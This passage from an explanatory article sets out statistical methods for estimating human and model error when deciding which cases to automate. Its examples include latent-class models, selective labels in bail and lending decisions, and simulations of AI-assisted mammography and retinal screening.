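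Latent-class methods apply the same idea to more answers and more complicated patterns of error. "Latent" means hidden, and refers to the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version for errors in patient records. Each expert has a table of the probability of giving each answer when each answer is true. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, the procedure repeats two steps:

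1. Using the current error rates, calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every case.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate every expert's error rates and how common each answer is.

The calculation can start from a majority vote. Suppose that after some steps, A's estimated error is 5%, B's and C's are 30%, and yes and no are equally often correct. On one case, A says yes while B and C say no. The probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.086 if the correct answer is yes and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.025 if it is no. The correct answer is therefore yes with a probability of 78%, although the majority said no. The next step counts this case as 0.78 of an error for B and for C, and 0.22 of an error for A. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

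Two experts' answers on one population are not enough to estimate their error rates. Their yes-or-no answers can combine in four ways, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each expert, and the share of people with the disease. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* by adding a second population with a different disease rate. If each expert's error rates are the same in both populations, this adds three numbers but only one unknown, making six of each.

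Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The estimates agree well with the earlier results, but this comparison covers only misses, not false alarms.

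The method has a second solution that fits the data equally well but counts every healthy person as diseased and every diseased person as healthy. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. A clinic would have to assume the same about its doctors, but that assumption may be wrong for the kinds of cases where automation would help most.

Using the method on mammogram readers would also require two groups of women in whom the readers make errors at the same rates. First-time and returning attenders have different cancer rates, but readers probably make errors at different rates in the two groups, since only returning women have earlier images for comparison.

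### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

All these methods assume that experts' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two radiologists reading the same image are much less likely to make independent errors. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model also assumes an expert's answer depends on the case only through its true label. Under this assumption, an expert is as likely to catch a faint cancer as an obvious one.

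Suppose experts A and B err on the same 25% of cases, while expert C errs independently on 10%. A and B never disagree, and each disagrees with C on 30% of cases. If all three are assumed to err independently, the only error rates that fit are 0% for A and B and 30% for C, which wrongly ranks C as the worst expert.

In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) simulated nearly the same situation, with a disease that affected 15% of people, and varied the dependence between the two less accurate observers.

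| Dependence between the two worse observers | Their estimated miss rate (true rate 25%) | Better observer's estimated miss rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 11% |
| Half the maximum | 13% | 23% |
| Maximum | 3% | 30% |

Rarer diseases made the bias worse. When only 5% of people had the disease, half the maximum dependence was enough to reduce the worse observers' estimated miss rate to about 1%. When all three observers shared mistakes, all three looked more accurate than they were. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance‐Rynard) reported that the bias is often fairly small but can be serious when a disease is rare and false alarms are common, as in population screening.

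When all the readers share mistakes, the estimate of human error, H(x), is too low, so a clinic using the comparison rule would automate too little. If only some readers share mistakes, the clinic may also replace the wrong readers.

Three observers produce just enough data to estimate the model's seven unknowns, leaving none to test whether the model fits. A fourth observer provides the extra data for that test. In Torrance's simulations with four observers, a standard test of fit usually detected dependence between observers when it was badly distorting the estimates. The bias was also smaller if the extra observer was independent of the others.

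Statisticians can add the dependence to the model, but this increases the number of unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that the data then contained too little information for a unique estimate. According to *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, standard methods need at least four tests to allow for dependence. With fewer, the results depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about the tests' accuracy. A sample of cases with known outcomes could supply the missing information, but analysts use disagreement to avoid needing such cases.

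GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method, gives every case its own difficulty. It sets the chance that an expert is right to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the expert's ability and β is how easy the case is. When β is close to zero, even a skilled expert is right only about half the time. GLAD can therefore account for mistakes that experts share because a case is hard for everyone, but not for mistakes that two particular experts share because of the same gap in training.

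### Why the experts disagree

Latent-class methods assume that whenever experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to ratings of whether content was safe, and the method counted legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. Medical questions more often have a true answer, but experts can still disagree for several reasons, which have different implications for automation.

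Experts may disagree because the available information does not determine the right answer. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain image have a disease and nothing in the image shows which ones. The lowest possible error is 30%, for the model and the doctors alike. If every doctor gave the likelier answer, they would never disagree and automation would change nothing. If each doctor instead said yes 70% of the time at random, two doctors would disagree on 42% of these cases and each would err on 42%, and a model that always said yes would reduce the error to 30%. Automation helps here only by removing the doctors' inconsistency, and another test might help far more.

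*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as a direct measure of irreducible ambiguity and trains a model to predict it. The HealthBench data suggest that this interpretation is often wrong. Physician graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases where a separate group of physicians had judged the medical question itself to be uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was unclear. Such disagreement is a reason to ask the patient another question before anyone decides. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians were grading a chatbot's answers, not diagnosing patients.

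Disagreement gives a stronger reason to automate when it comes from carelessness. *When Experts Disagree* (2025) studied two annotators who marked blood vessels in X-ray images. When only one had marked a vessel, other raters sided with that annotator 76% of the time for one annotator and 84% for the other. This suggests that the other annotator had usually overlooked a vessel, although raters may also be inclined to accept a mark they are shown. The raters also disputed 35% of the places where neither annotator had marked a vessel. If the raters were right, both annotators missed many of the same vessels, and a disagreement score would not show those errors.

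Doctors can disagree with their own earlier judgments. Raghu and colleagues cite a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. A model that gives the same answer every time avoids this inconsistency, though it may be consistently wrong. A second human reading would also catch many slips, so the clinic has to compare the model with that option.

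Experts may also disagree because they apply different cut-offs to the same evidence. In England, low-volume readers recall more women than high-volume ones without finding more cancers. A model with one fixed cut-off would remove this disagreement, but it would reduce harm only if the cut-off reflected how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. A clinic that knows the right cut-off could also ask its readers to use it. In the HealthBench data, differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements.

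An organisation might decide that mistakes matter less on cases where experts disagree. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses the size of the disagreement to weight a classifier's errors. Under the comparison rule, this weight would multiply the model's error and the human's equally, so it would not change which is lower. But if the organisation also counts the cost of human time, a lower weight on contested cases weakens the reason to defer them to a human, even though a clinic would normally send those cases for a second opinion.

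A clinic can find out which causes of disagreement matter by collecting a little more data. Showing each reader some of the same cases twice, weeks apart, measures the reader's carelessness and other inconsistency. Comparing how often readers recall patients from the same set of cases shows whether their cut-offs differ. Giving readers the patient's notes or earlier images shows how much disagreement comes from missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate physicians' momentary inconsistency from stable differences in how they judged particular cases, because no physician in their data had graded the same case twice.

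## When the true outcome is missing or was set by humans

Counting errors against true outcomes is more direct than inferring them from disagreement, but human decisions often determine which outcomes are known. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. If a reader passes a mammogram as normal, the woman gets no biopsy, and a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data that include the true outcome only for some cases, depending on what the human decided.

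The table shows an invented judge and an invented mammogram reader, each with 1,000 cases. Detaining a defendant counts as an error if that person would not have reoffended.

| | Errors where the outcome is known | Errors where it is unknown | Apparent error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 140 of 700 released | 180 of 300 detained | 20% | 32% |
| Reader | 42 of 50 recalled | 2 of 950 cleared | 84% | 4.4% |

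Counting only the known outcomes makes the judge look too accurate and the reader look far too inaccurate. The clinic could instead assume that every cleared woman is healthy, which gives an error of 4.2%, close to the true rate. But the reader would then seem to have missed no cancers, when the reader actually missed 2 out of 10. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reader's weighted total would be 42 instead of 82.

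Selective labels also affect the estimate of the model's error. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a small-loans company where loan officers had made the past decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But there was no repayment record to check when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

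### Follow-up, and comparing lenient with strict judges

For mammograms, the simplest remedy is to wait. This works if missed cancers eventually come to light and the clinic can tell them from cancers that began after the screen, which is difficult for interval cancers. Testing a random sample of cleared women would be quicker, but in the example above, a sample of 100 would contain neither of the two missed cancers about 80% of the time. Waiting does not help with the detained defendants, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

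Courts have a different source of evidence, because a more lenient judge might have released a defendant whom another judge detained. Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to three judges, so that each judge gets the same mix of people.

| Judge | Released, per 100 | Released and reoffended | Detained | Share who would reoffend if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 15 | 10 | 15% to 25% |
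| B | 80 | 16 | 20 | 16% to 36% |
| C | 60 | 8 | 40 | 8% to 48% |

The low end of each range assumes that no detained defendants would have reoffended, and the high end assumes that all of them would. Since the mix of people is the same, the true share must lie in all three ranges, between 16% and 25%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) prove in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that bounds of this kind cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

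The same figures give a range for each judge's error. Suppose R defendants per 100 would reoffend if released, and the judge detains d and releases f who reoffend. Then R − f of the detentions are right and the rest are wrong, so:

> judge's errors per 100 = f + d − (R − f) = 2f + d − R

Judge A makes 40 − R errors per 100 defendants, which is between 15 and 24, and judge C makes 56 − R, which is between 31 and 40. Whatever R is, judge C makes 16 more errors than judge A.

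*The Selective Labels Problem* tests models with a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Contraction starts with the people released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are known, and has the model detain more of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Suppose the model detains 30 of the 90 defendants judge A released, and 10 of those 30 reoffended. Of the 60 people still free, 5 reoffended, compared with 8 of the 60 judge C released. By the formula above, this is 6 fewer errors per 100 defendants. Because the method keeps judge A's 10 detentions, it tests the model as an addition to a lenient judge, not as a replacement.

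These comparisons fail if the court gives the more serious cases to the stricter judge. The comparison rule also needs separate figures for each kind of case, which leaves far fewer defendants per judge.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the true share can be calculated exactly. It holds, for example, if unrecorded information changes every decision-maker's chance of releasing someone by the same amount, but they consider it too strong for most real settings. They tested the bounds and the exact formula on 10,459 loan applications with ten simulated loan officers. Models trained using the bounds were more accurate, even when the condition held, perhaps because the formula relies on a ratio that is hard to estimate.

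### Bounds from a bail trial

Bounds can be enough to settle a comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. Requiring cash bail counted as an error if the person would not have offended on a signature bond.

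In 20.7% of the cases without a recommendation, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are known. In 9.4%, the judge required cash bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. When the judge and the PSA disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the unknown outcomes can change the difference between their error rates by at most 9.4 percentage points in either direction.

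Only about 5% of people in the trial were arrested for or otherwise linked to new violent crime. Suppose the figure was 10% among those the judge released against the PSA's recommendation. The PSA would then be wrong about 90% of that group and the judge about 10%, which would make the PSA's overall error rate 16.6 points higher than the judge's. Even if the PSA were right about everyone in the unknown 9.4%, its error rate would still be 7.2 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues' full analysis narrows the bounds by using both halves of the trial and each person's characteristics. It also found that the PSA alone would make significantly more errors than the judge about violent crime, with many more unnecessary bail orders.

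That result gives both kinds of error equal weight. Among the known cases in the illustration, the PSA would catch one extra violent offender for every nine unnecessary bail orders. A court that considered a violent crime more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary bail order would therefore favour the PSA on those cases.

To divide cases between a model and a human, Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious version of the comparison rule:

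> Automate only if the highest possible value of M(x) − H(x) is below zero.

Suppose the data show only that the model's error is somewhere between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than the human's. The cautious rule defers these cases to the human. A court that wanted to limit its largest possible loss would automate them, because wrongly automating would raise the error by at most 2 points, while wrongly deferring could raise it by 8.

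### Treating consistent decisions as correct

Lenient judges' cases cannot supply the missing outcomes when no judge releases the defendant. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A standard correction for selective labels gives more weight to cases whose outcomes are known but were unlikely to become known, so a case that had a 5% chance of its outcome becoming known counts 20 times. The correction cannot be used when that chance is zero, because there are no known outcomes to weight.

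De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest filling in missing outcomes with the experts' judgements. They train a model to predict what the human will decide. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that the human will make the decision that reveals the outcome, they assume the human is right and use the human's judgement as the true outcome.

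They tested this on calls concerning 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The outcome was whether the child was living in care within two years. The data included this outcome only for cases that a call worker had sent for investigation. The method made little difference, because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to reject. The team then altered the data to include many such calls. A model trained only on known outcomes performed very badly on the full range of calls, but tests on the known outcomes alone did not show this.

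Many organisations have only one expert's decision on each case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) check whether a predicted decision depends on the past decisions of many experts or of only one or two. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

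Treating agreement among experts as the truth may be an acceptable risk when training a model, but it makes the comparison rule circular. Human error is then zero by definition on the cases where experts agree, so the rule will never automate those cases, however accurate the model is.

### Information that only the expert has

Experts often act on information that is not in the data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge detains 20 of them because of how they behaved in court, and 12 of those 20 would have reoffended if released. Of the 80 the judge releases, 8 reoffend. An analyst with only the records might apply the same 10% rate to the detained defendants and estimate that 2 of them would have reoffended.

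| | Analyst's estimate | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 26 | 16 |
| Model that releases all 100 | 10 | 20 |

The analyst would automate these cases even though the judge handles them better.

People with more information than an algorithm can still make worse decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. A court therefore has to measure whether, and by how much, its judges' extra information improves their decisions.

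The same problem arises with medical treatments, where doctors see how a patient does only on the treatment they chose. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give an example in which all patients look the same in the data, but half have an unrecorded trait. Patients with the trait get a benefit of 2 if treated and 0 if not, while the others get 0 if treated and 1 if not. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with the trait and 20% of the others, for an average benefit of 1.2. Treating everyone would give an average of 1.0. But the treated patients in the records have an average benefit of 1.6, because 80% of them have the trait. Software that used 1.6 as its estimate for treating everyone would replace the doctors with a worse policy.

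Gao and Yin's method sets a limit, Γ, on how much hidden information can change the odds that a patient gets treatment. In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 going by the records alone, and the doctors' knowledge changes them to 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, so Γ is 4. The software then uses the worst case within this limit, which here is that the treated patients who benefited had an 80% chance of treatment and those who did not had a 20% chance. Among 100 treated patients, 80 benefited and 20 did not. Dividing each number by its group's chance of treatment gives 100 for both, so the estimated benefit of treating everyone falls to 1.0. This is below the doctors' 1.2, so the software defers to them.

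Someone has to choose Γ, either from knowledge of how the doctors work or by estimating it from data. In one of Gao and Yin's simulations, setting it much too low removed the method's benefit. In tests based on loan and stroke data, setting it too high reduced the benefit without eliminating it. Gao and Yin simulated most of the human decisions in these experiments, but one test used the answers of five people who had labelled scientific text.

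An earlier method, in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), defers to the expert whenever the range of possible treatment effects includes zero. Like Chow's rule, it doesn't depend on whether the expert would do better. Gao and Yin compare the expected result of the model's decision with that of the doctor's decision, including the cost of the doctor's time. If the doctor's extra information is valuable enough, deferring is still better even when the model makes the best possible use of the recorded data.

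### Panel verdicts as the reference standard

When no case has a biopsy or later outcome, researchers often use an expert panel's verdict as the correct answer. An expert who disagrees with the panel then counts as wrong, even when the panel is mistaken. A model trained on panel verdicts learns to reproduce them, including their mistakes, which gives it an advantage when another such panel sets the test answers.

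Suppose a panel is wrong on 5 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An expert gets those 5 right but is wrong on 4 other cases. A model repeats all 5 of the panel's mistakes and is wrong on 2 more cases.

| | Actual error | Error measured against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4% | 9% |
| Model | 7% | 2% |

The comparison rule would automate these cases, although the expert makes fewer mistakes. In general, the measured difference between a model and an expert on yes-or-no cases can be off by up to twice the panel's own error rate. Here the panel's error rate is 5%, and the measured difference is off by 10 points, turning a true 3-point advantage for the expert into a measured 7-point advantage for the model. If the panel's error rate were known to be at most 1%, a measured 7-point advantage for the model would mean a true advantage of at least 5 points.

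The panel's error rate is usually unknown, and latent-class methods can estimate it only by making assumptions about how experts' mistakes are related. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone cannot show whether labels are biased. If a panel finds less disease in one group of patients, the group may be healthier or the panel may be overlooking disease. Researchers can check a sample of verdicts against biopsies or later scans. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation explain who chose the labels and how, and identify those that depended on individual judgement.

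Even an outcome recorded later may depend on human decisions. On the Allegheny County hotline, the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home. If a call worker asks for an investigation of a child at risk, and the family gets help and the child stays at home, the worker's decision counts as wrong. The social worker's visit may also have reduced the risk.

### Keeping evidence after automation

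Once a clinic automates a kind of case, it no longer gets human decisions on those cases. For the cases it still defers to humans, it can also run the model and compare the two sets of answers. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) examines this comparison. In a test on tweets that might contain hate speech, humans were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the 10% of tweets that the best system deferred. On chest X-rays, deferring about a fifth of the images raised accuracy on the deferred images of men by 26 points but produced no statistically significant gain for women.

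Automated cases have no human answer to compare with the model's. Palomba and colleagues therefore use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the cut-off for deferral. These cases are almost alike, but humans decide those above the cut-off and the model decides those below it. If humans err on 4% of the cases just above the cut-off and the model errs on 6% of those just below it, the clinic should defer slightly more cases.

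The method assumes that both error rates change smoothly near the cut-off, and it needs many cases close to it. It provides no evidence about cases far from the cut-off, where the clinic may be automating most of its work. Most estimates on real datasets were not statistically significant, possibly because the test sets were small or because the human and the model were about equally accurate there.

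Human error on deferred cases is a poor estimate of human error on automated ones. The two sets of cases usually differ, and the mix of cases people see can itself affect their accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified pictures of galaxies that a model had deferred. Those who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than those who saw a balanced mix.

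A more direct remedy is the random human review of automated cases mentioned earlier, with readers who do not see the model's answer. Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that a system defers at random, but a clinic can choose to do so for a small share of its cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in error at the usual 95% confidence level, it needs roughly:

> number of reviews = 7.85 × share of cases where human and model disagree / (difference in error)²

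On the easy cases in the 100-case example, the model errs on 1% and the human on 3%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 3.94% of cases, so the clinic needs 7.85 × 0.0394 / 0.02², or about 770 reviews. A clinic that automates 8,000 cases a year could get these by having a human read about one in ten of them. If the human's error were 2%, the clinic would need about 2,300 reviews.

The clinic needs the true answer only for cases where the human and the model disagree, because when they agree on a yes-or-no case, both are right or both are wrong. With 770 reviews, that is about 30 cases. In breast screening, the clinic can get the answer by giving further tests to every woman whom either the reader or the model would recall, since every disagreement includes one recall. This would be harder for courts, because if the model would detain someone and the judge would not, the court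 can learn who was right only by releasing the defendant.

The clinic can also review a larger share of the cases where the comparison is close. It might review 1 in 5 cases near the cut-off and 1 in 20 elsewhere, then count each reviewed case 5 or 20 times, respectively, to correct for the difference. Every automated case needs some chance of review, or the clinic will again have a group of cases on which it cannot measure human error.

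## Simulations on past cases

Before a clinic automates any decisions, researchers can use past cases to test a rule for dividing decisions between the model and the human. For each case, they need the model's output, the human's recorded decision and the true answer. They apply the rule to choose either the model's decision or the human's, then count how many of the chosen decisions were wrong. This puts no patient at risk, and researchers can compare many rules on the same data.

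### Eye photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested their triage score on referral decisions for retinal photographs with adjudicated grades. They compared the model with a doctor drawn at random from those who had graded each photograph. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and the model on about 4%. The best division of the photographs between doctors and the model had an error rate of about 3.5%.

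Part of that gain came from extra human effort per photograph. If the model graded half the photographs, each of the others got grades from two doctors instead of one. The extra grades also came from the records, so no doctor did additional work for the simulation.

The team ranked photographs once by predicted errors and once by true errors, which a clinic would not have for new patients. The ranking by true errors gave much larger gains, and the paper's text does not specify which ranking produced the 3.5%. For both rankings, the team tried automating different shares of the test photographs and picked the share that worked best on them, which makes the result slightly optimistic. The finding that doctors did better on about 5% of photographs is based on true errors.

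As noted earlier, the team trained both error predictors on disagreement. One learned to predict whether two halves of a photograph's grades would give different answers, and the other whether the model would differ from the doctors. Neither quantity is an error rate, but subtracting one from the other can still give the right choice. Suppose each half is a single grade, the model's decision is also checked against a single grade, and all mistakes are independent. Then:

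> chance that two doctors differ − chance that the model and a doctor differ = (H − M) × (1 − 2H)

As long as H is below 50%, this is positive exactly when the human's error is higher than the model's. If doctors err on 5% of some kind of case and the model errs on 8%, two doctors disagree on 9.5% of those cases, and the model and a doctor disagree on 12.2%. The method therefore correctly gives these cases to the doctor. It favours the model too much if the model and a doctor make the same mistakes more often than two doctors do. That could easily happen here, because the model learned from doctors' grades.

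In the simulation, the model made no errors on the 35% of photographs it was least uncertain about, in any of three training runs. When the team instead ranked photographs by the predicted difference between human and model error, the error-free share rose to 44%.

Raghu and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but they cite Krause and colleagues as its source, whose validation set had 1,958 photographs from 998 people. If they used that set, the improvement from 4% to 3.5% is about ten photographs. The two error-free groups would contain about 685 and 860 photographs, so by the rule of three their true error rates could be as high as 0.44% and 0.35%. Most people contributed two photographs, which are not independent, so counting people instead would roughly double both limits. If doctors err on 1% of the photographs in the larger group, a limit of 0.35% supports automating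 that group only if λ, the extra weight on the model's errors, is below about 3.

A second test set gave weaker results. It had no adjudicated grades, so half of each photograph's grades served as the correct answer and the other half as the doctors' grades. The model's error was about 10%, and doctors did better on about 10% of photographs. The error-free group was at most 24% of the set, and only 10% with the separate error predictors, because of the two early errors in one training run.

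### Two certainty thresholds for mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger set of records, 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. The German company Vara funded the study and employed four of its six authors. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference settles suspicious cases. The study's human baseline was a single radiologist's original decision, before any conference.

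The model scores each examination for how likely it is to show cancer. It alone classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and the radiologist decides the rest. The team tried different pairs of thresholds on a validation set and added up the errors of the model and the radiologists for each pair. They preferred the pair that found the most cancers without raising more false alarms than the radiologists had. In the validation set, 97% of cancers scored above that pair's lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below its upper threshold. Human error affects the choice of thresholds only through the total for each pair, and the method never estimates a radiologist's error on an individual case.

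The table shows the results at two sites whose data the team had not used to build the model. The data from these sites include 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the mix in ordinary screening. The last column gives the share of examinations that the model correctly cleared on its own.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Correctly cleared by model |
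|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, so a comparison of averages would have automated nothing. But with the preferred thresholds, the divided system did better on both measures than either did alone. Among women the team had held back for testing at the six sites that supplied the training data, the divided system found 89.7% of cancers, compared with 85.7% for the radiologist. The model correctly cleared 60.7% of examinations.

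The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the thresholds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists workload savings of 62.6% in a Danish simulation, 41.4% in Western Australia and 38.3% to 43.7% in three British regions. It does not average them, because the choice of threshold determines the saving.

The improvement was fairly even across groups of women. At the two new sites, the divided system's sensitivity was 2.5 percentage points higher for invasive cancers and 4.9 points higher for cancers that had not yet spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. It found more cancers of every size and did not do significantly worse than radiologists in any subgroup, while the model alone did in several. Its sensitivity was either higher than the radiologist's or not significantly lower at all eight sites and with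 all three makes of scanner. The tests excluded other makes, which produced 12% of the images.

All the extra cancers detected were due to the upper threshold. Clearing women automatically can only miss cancers that a radiologist would have caught, so any gain in sensitivity must come from women whom the model flags and the radiologist would have cleared. In the simulation, the model's decision stands for all of these women. In the product that Leibig and colleagues describe, the flag is only a warning that appears when the radiologist is about to clear the woman. If radiologists dismissed every warning, the system would find fewer cancers than radiologists do now.

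The study also left out interval cancers. A larger Norwegian simulation, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, included them. Its model also had one score for clearing women and another for flagging them. The 70% of examinations rated safest by the model contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening (1.8%), but 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%). Counting only cancers found at screening would therefore miss most of the cancers in the examinations that a clinic would leave to the model.

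This does not count against the model in a comparison with the radiologists, who had missed all the interval cancers too. The 3% of examinations with the highest suspicion scores contained 344 of these cancers. If the model had decided alone at both ends of the score range, it would have missed 107 cancers that the radiologists found and flagged 344 that they missed, though further tests might not have confirmed all 344 at that stage. By leaving out interval cancers, Leibig and colleagues probably made the radiologists look better than they were.

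### Learning from past decisions where to defer

CoDoC, developed at Google, makes explicit use of the human's record at each level of the model's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it as an addition to an existing diagnostic model that a hospital cannot alter. It needs three facts about each past case, namely the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer, and never uses the image. It learns as follows:

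1. Choose a cut-off above which the model's answer is "disease", and decide how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared).
2. Separate the past cases into diseased patients the clinician caught, diseased patients the clinician missed, healthy patients the clinician cleared and healthy patients the clinician wrongly recalled.
3. For each group, estimate how common each score is. The method replaces every past case with a small bump centred on its score and adds the bumps together, which smooths out accidents of a small sample.
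4. At each score, calculate how much sensitivity and specificity would change if the clinician decided instead of the model.
5. Defer at the scores where the weighted change is positive.

Suppose sensitivity and specificity have equal weight. The model would clear everyone who scores below the cut-off, including patients in two ranges. The very low range contains 1% of all diseased patients and 60% of all healthy ones, and the range just below the cut-off contains 8% of the diseased and 10% of the healthy. The clinician would catch half the diseased patients in each range, but would wrongly recall 3% of the healthy patients in the very low range and 10% of those just below the cut-off.

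| Range of scores | Sensitivity gained by deferring | Specificity lost by deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | Automate |
| Just below the cut-off | 4.0 points | 1.0 point | Defer |

Searching directly for the best thresholds, as Leibig and colleagues did, gives almost the same result as CoDoC when there are many past cases. With few cases, many pairs of thresholds do equally well on the past data but not on new patients. CoDoC did better than the direct search on a set of American mammograms with only 26 cancers for learning where to defer.

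The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. It therefore included interval cancers, which Leibig and colleagues' test did not.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
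| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The main result is the comparison between the last row of the table and double reading. The paper summarises it as 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. The rounded figures in the table give a slightly smaller drop in false positives, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or about a fifth.

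Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with only the first reader as more accurate than double reading, while using 15% of one reader's work. It raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, meaning it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study's statistical tests allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 5 points before counting it as worse. A programme that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm would probably reject this version.

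On the American set with few cancers, CoDoC cleared 90.9% of healthy women, compared with 84.5% for a single radiologist, and needed 53% fewer human readings. Both detected 29 of 30 cancers, a sensitivity of 96.7%. With so few cancers, the true sensitivity could be from about 83% to 99%.

CoDoC also adjusted to groups of patients without data on who belonged to them. On the English data, the model raised more false alarms than the readers among women over 70. Using only the women's scores, CoDoC deferred more of their cases to the readers. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but CoDoC still did not outperform the readers for this group.

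### When there is nothing to gain from deferring

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. They used X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for learning and half for testing. The decision was whether to send each person for a laboratory test of sputum, whose result served as the true answer. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

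| Program | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 68.3% | −0.4 points |
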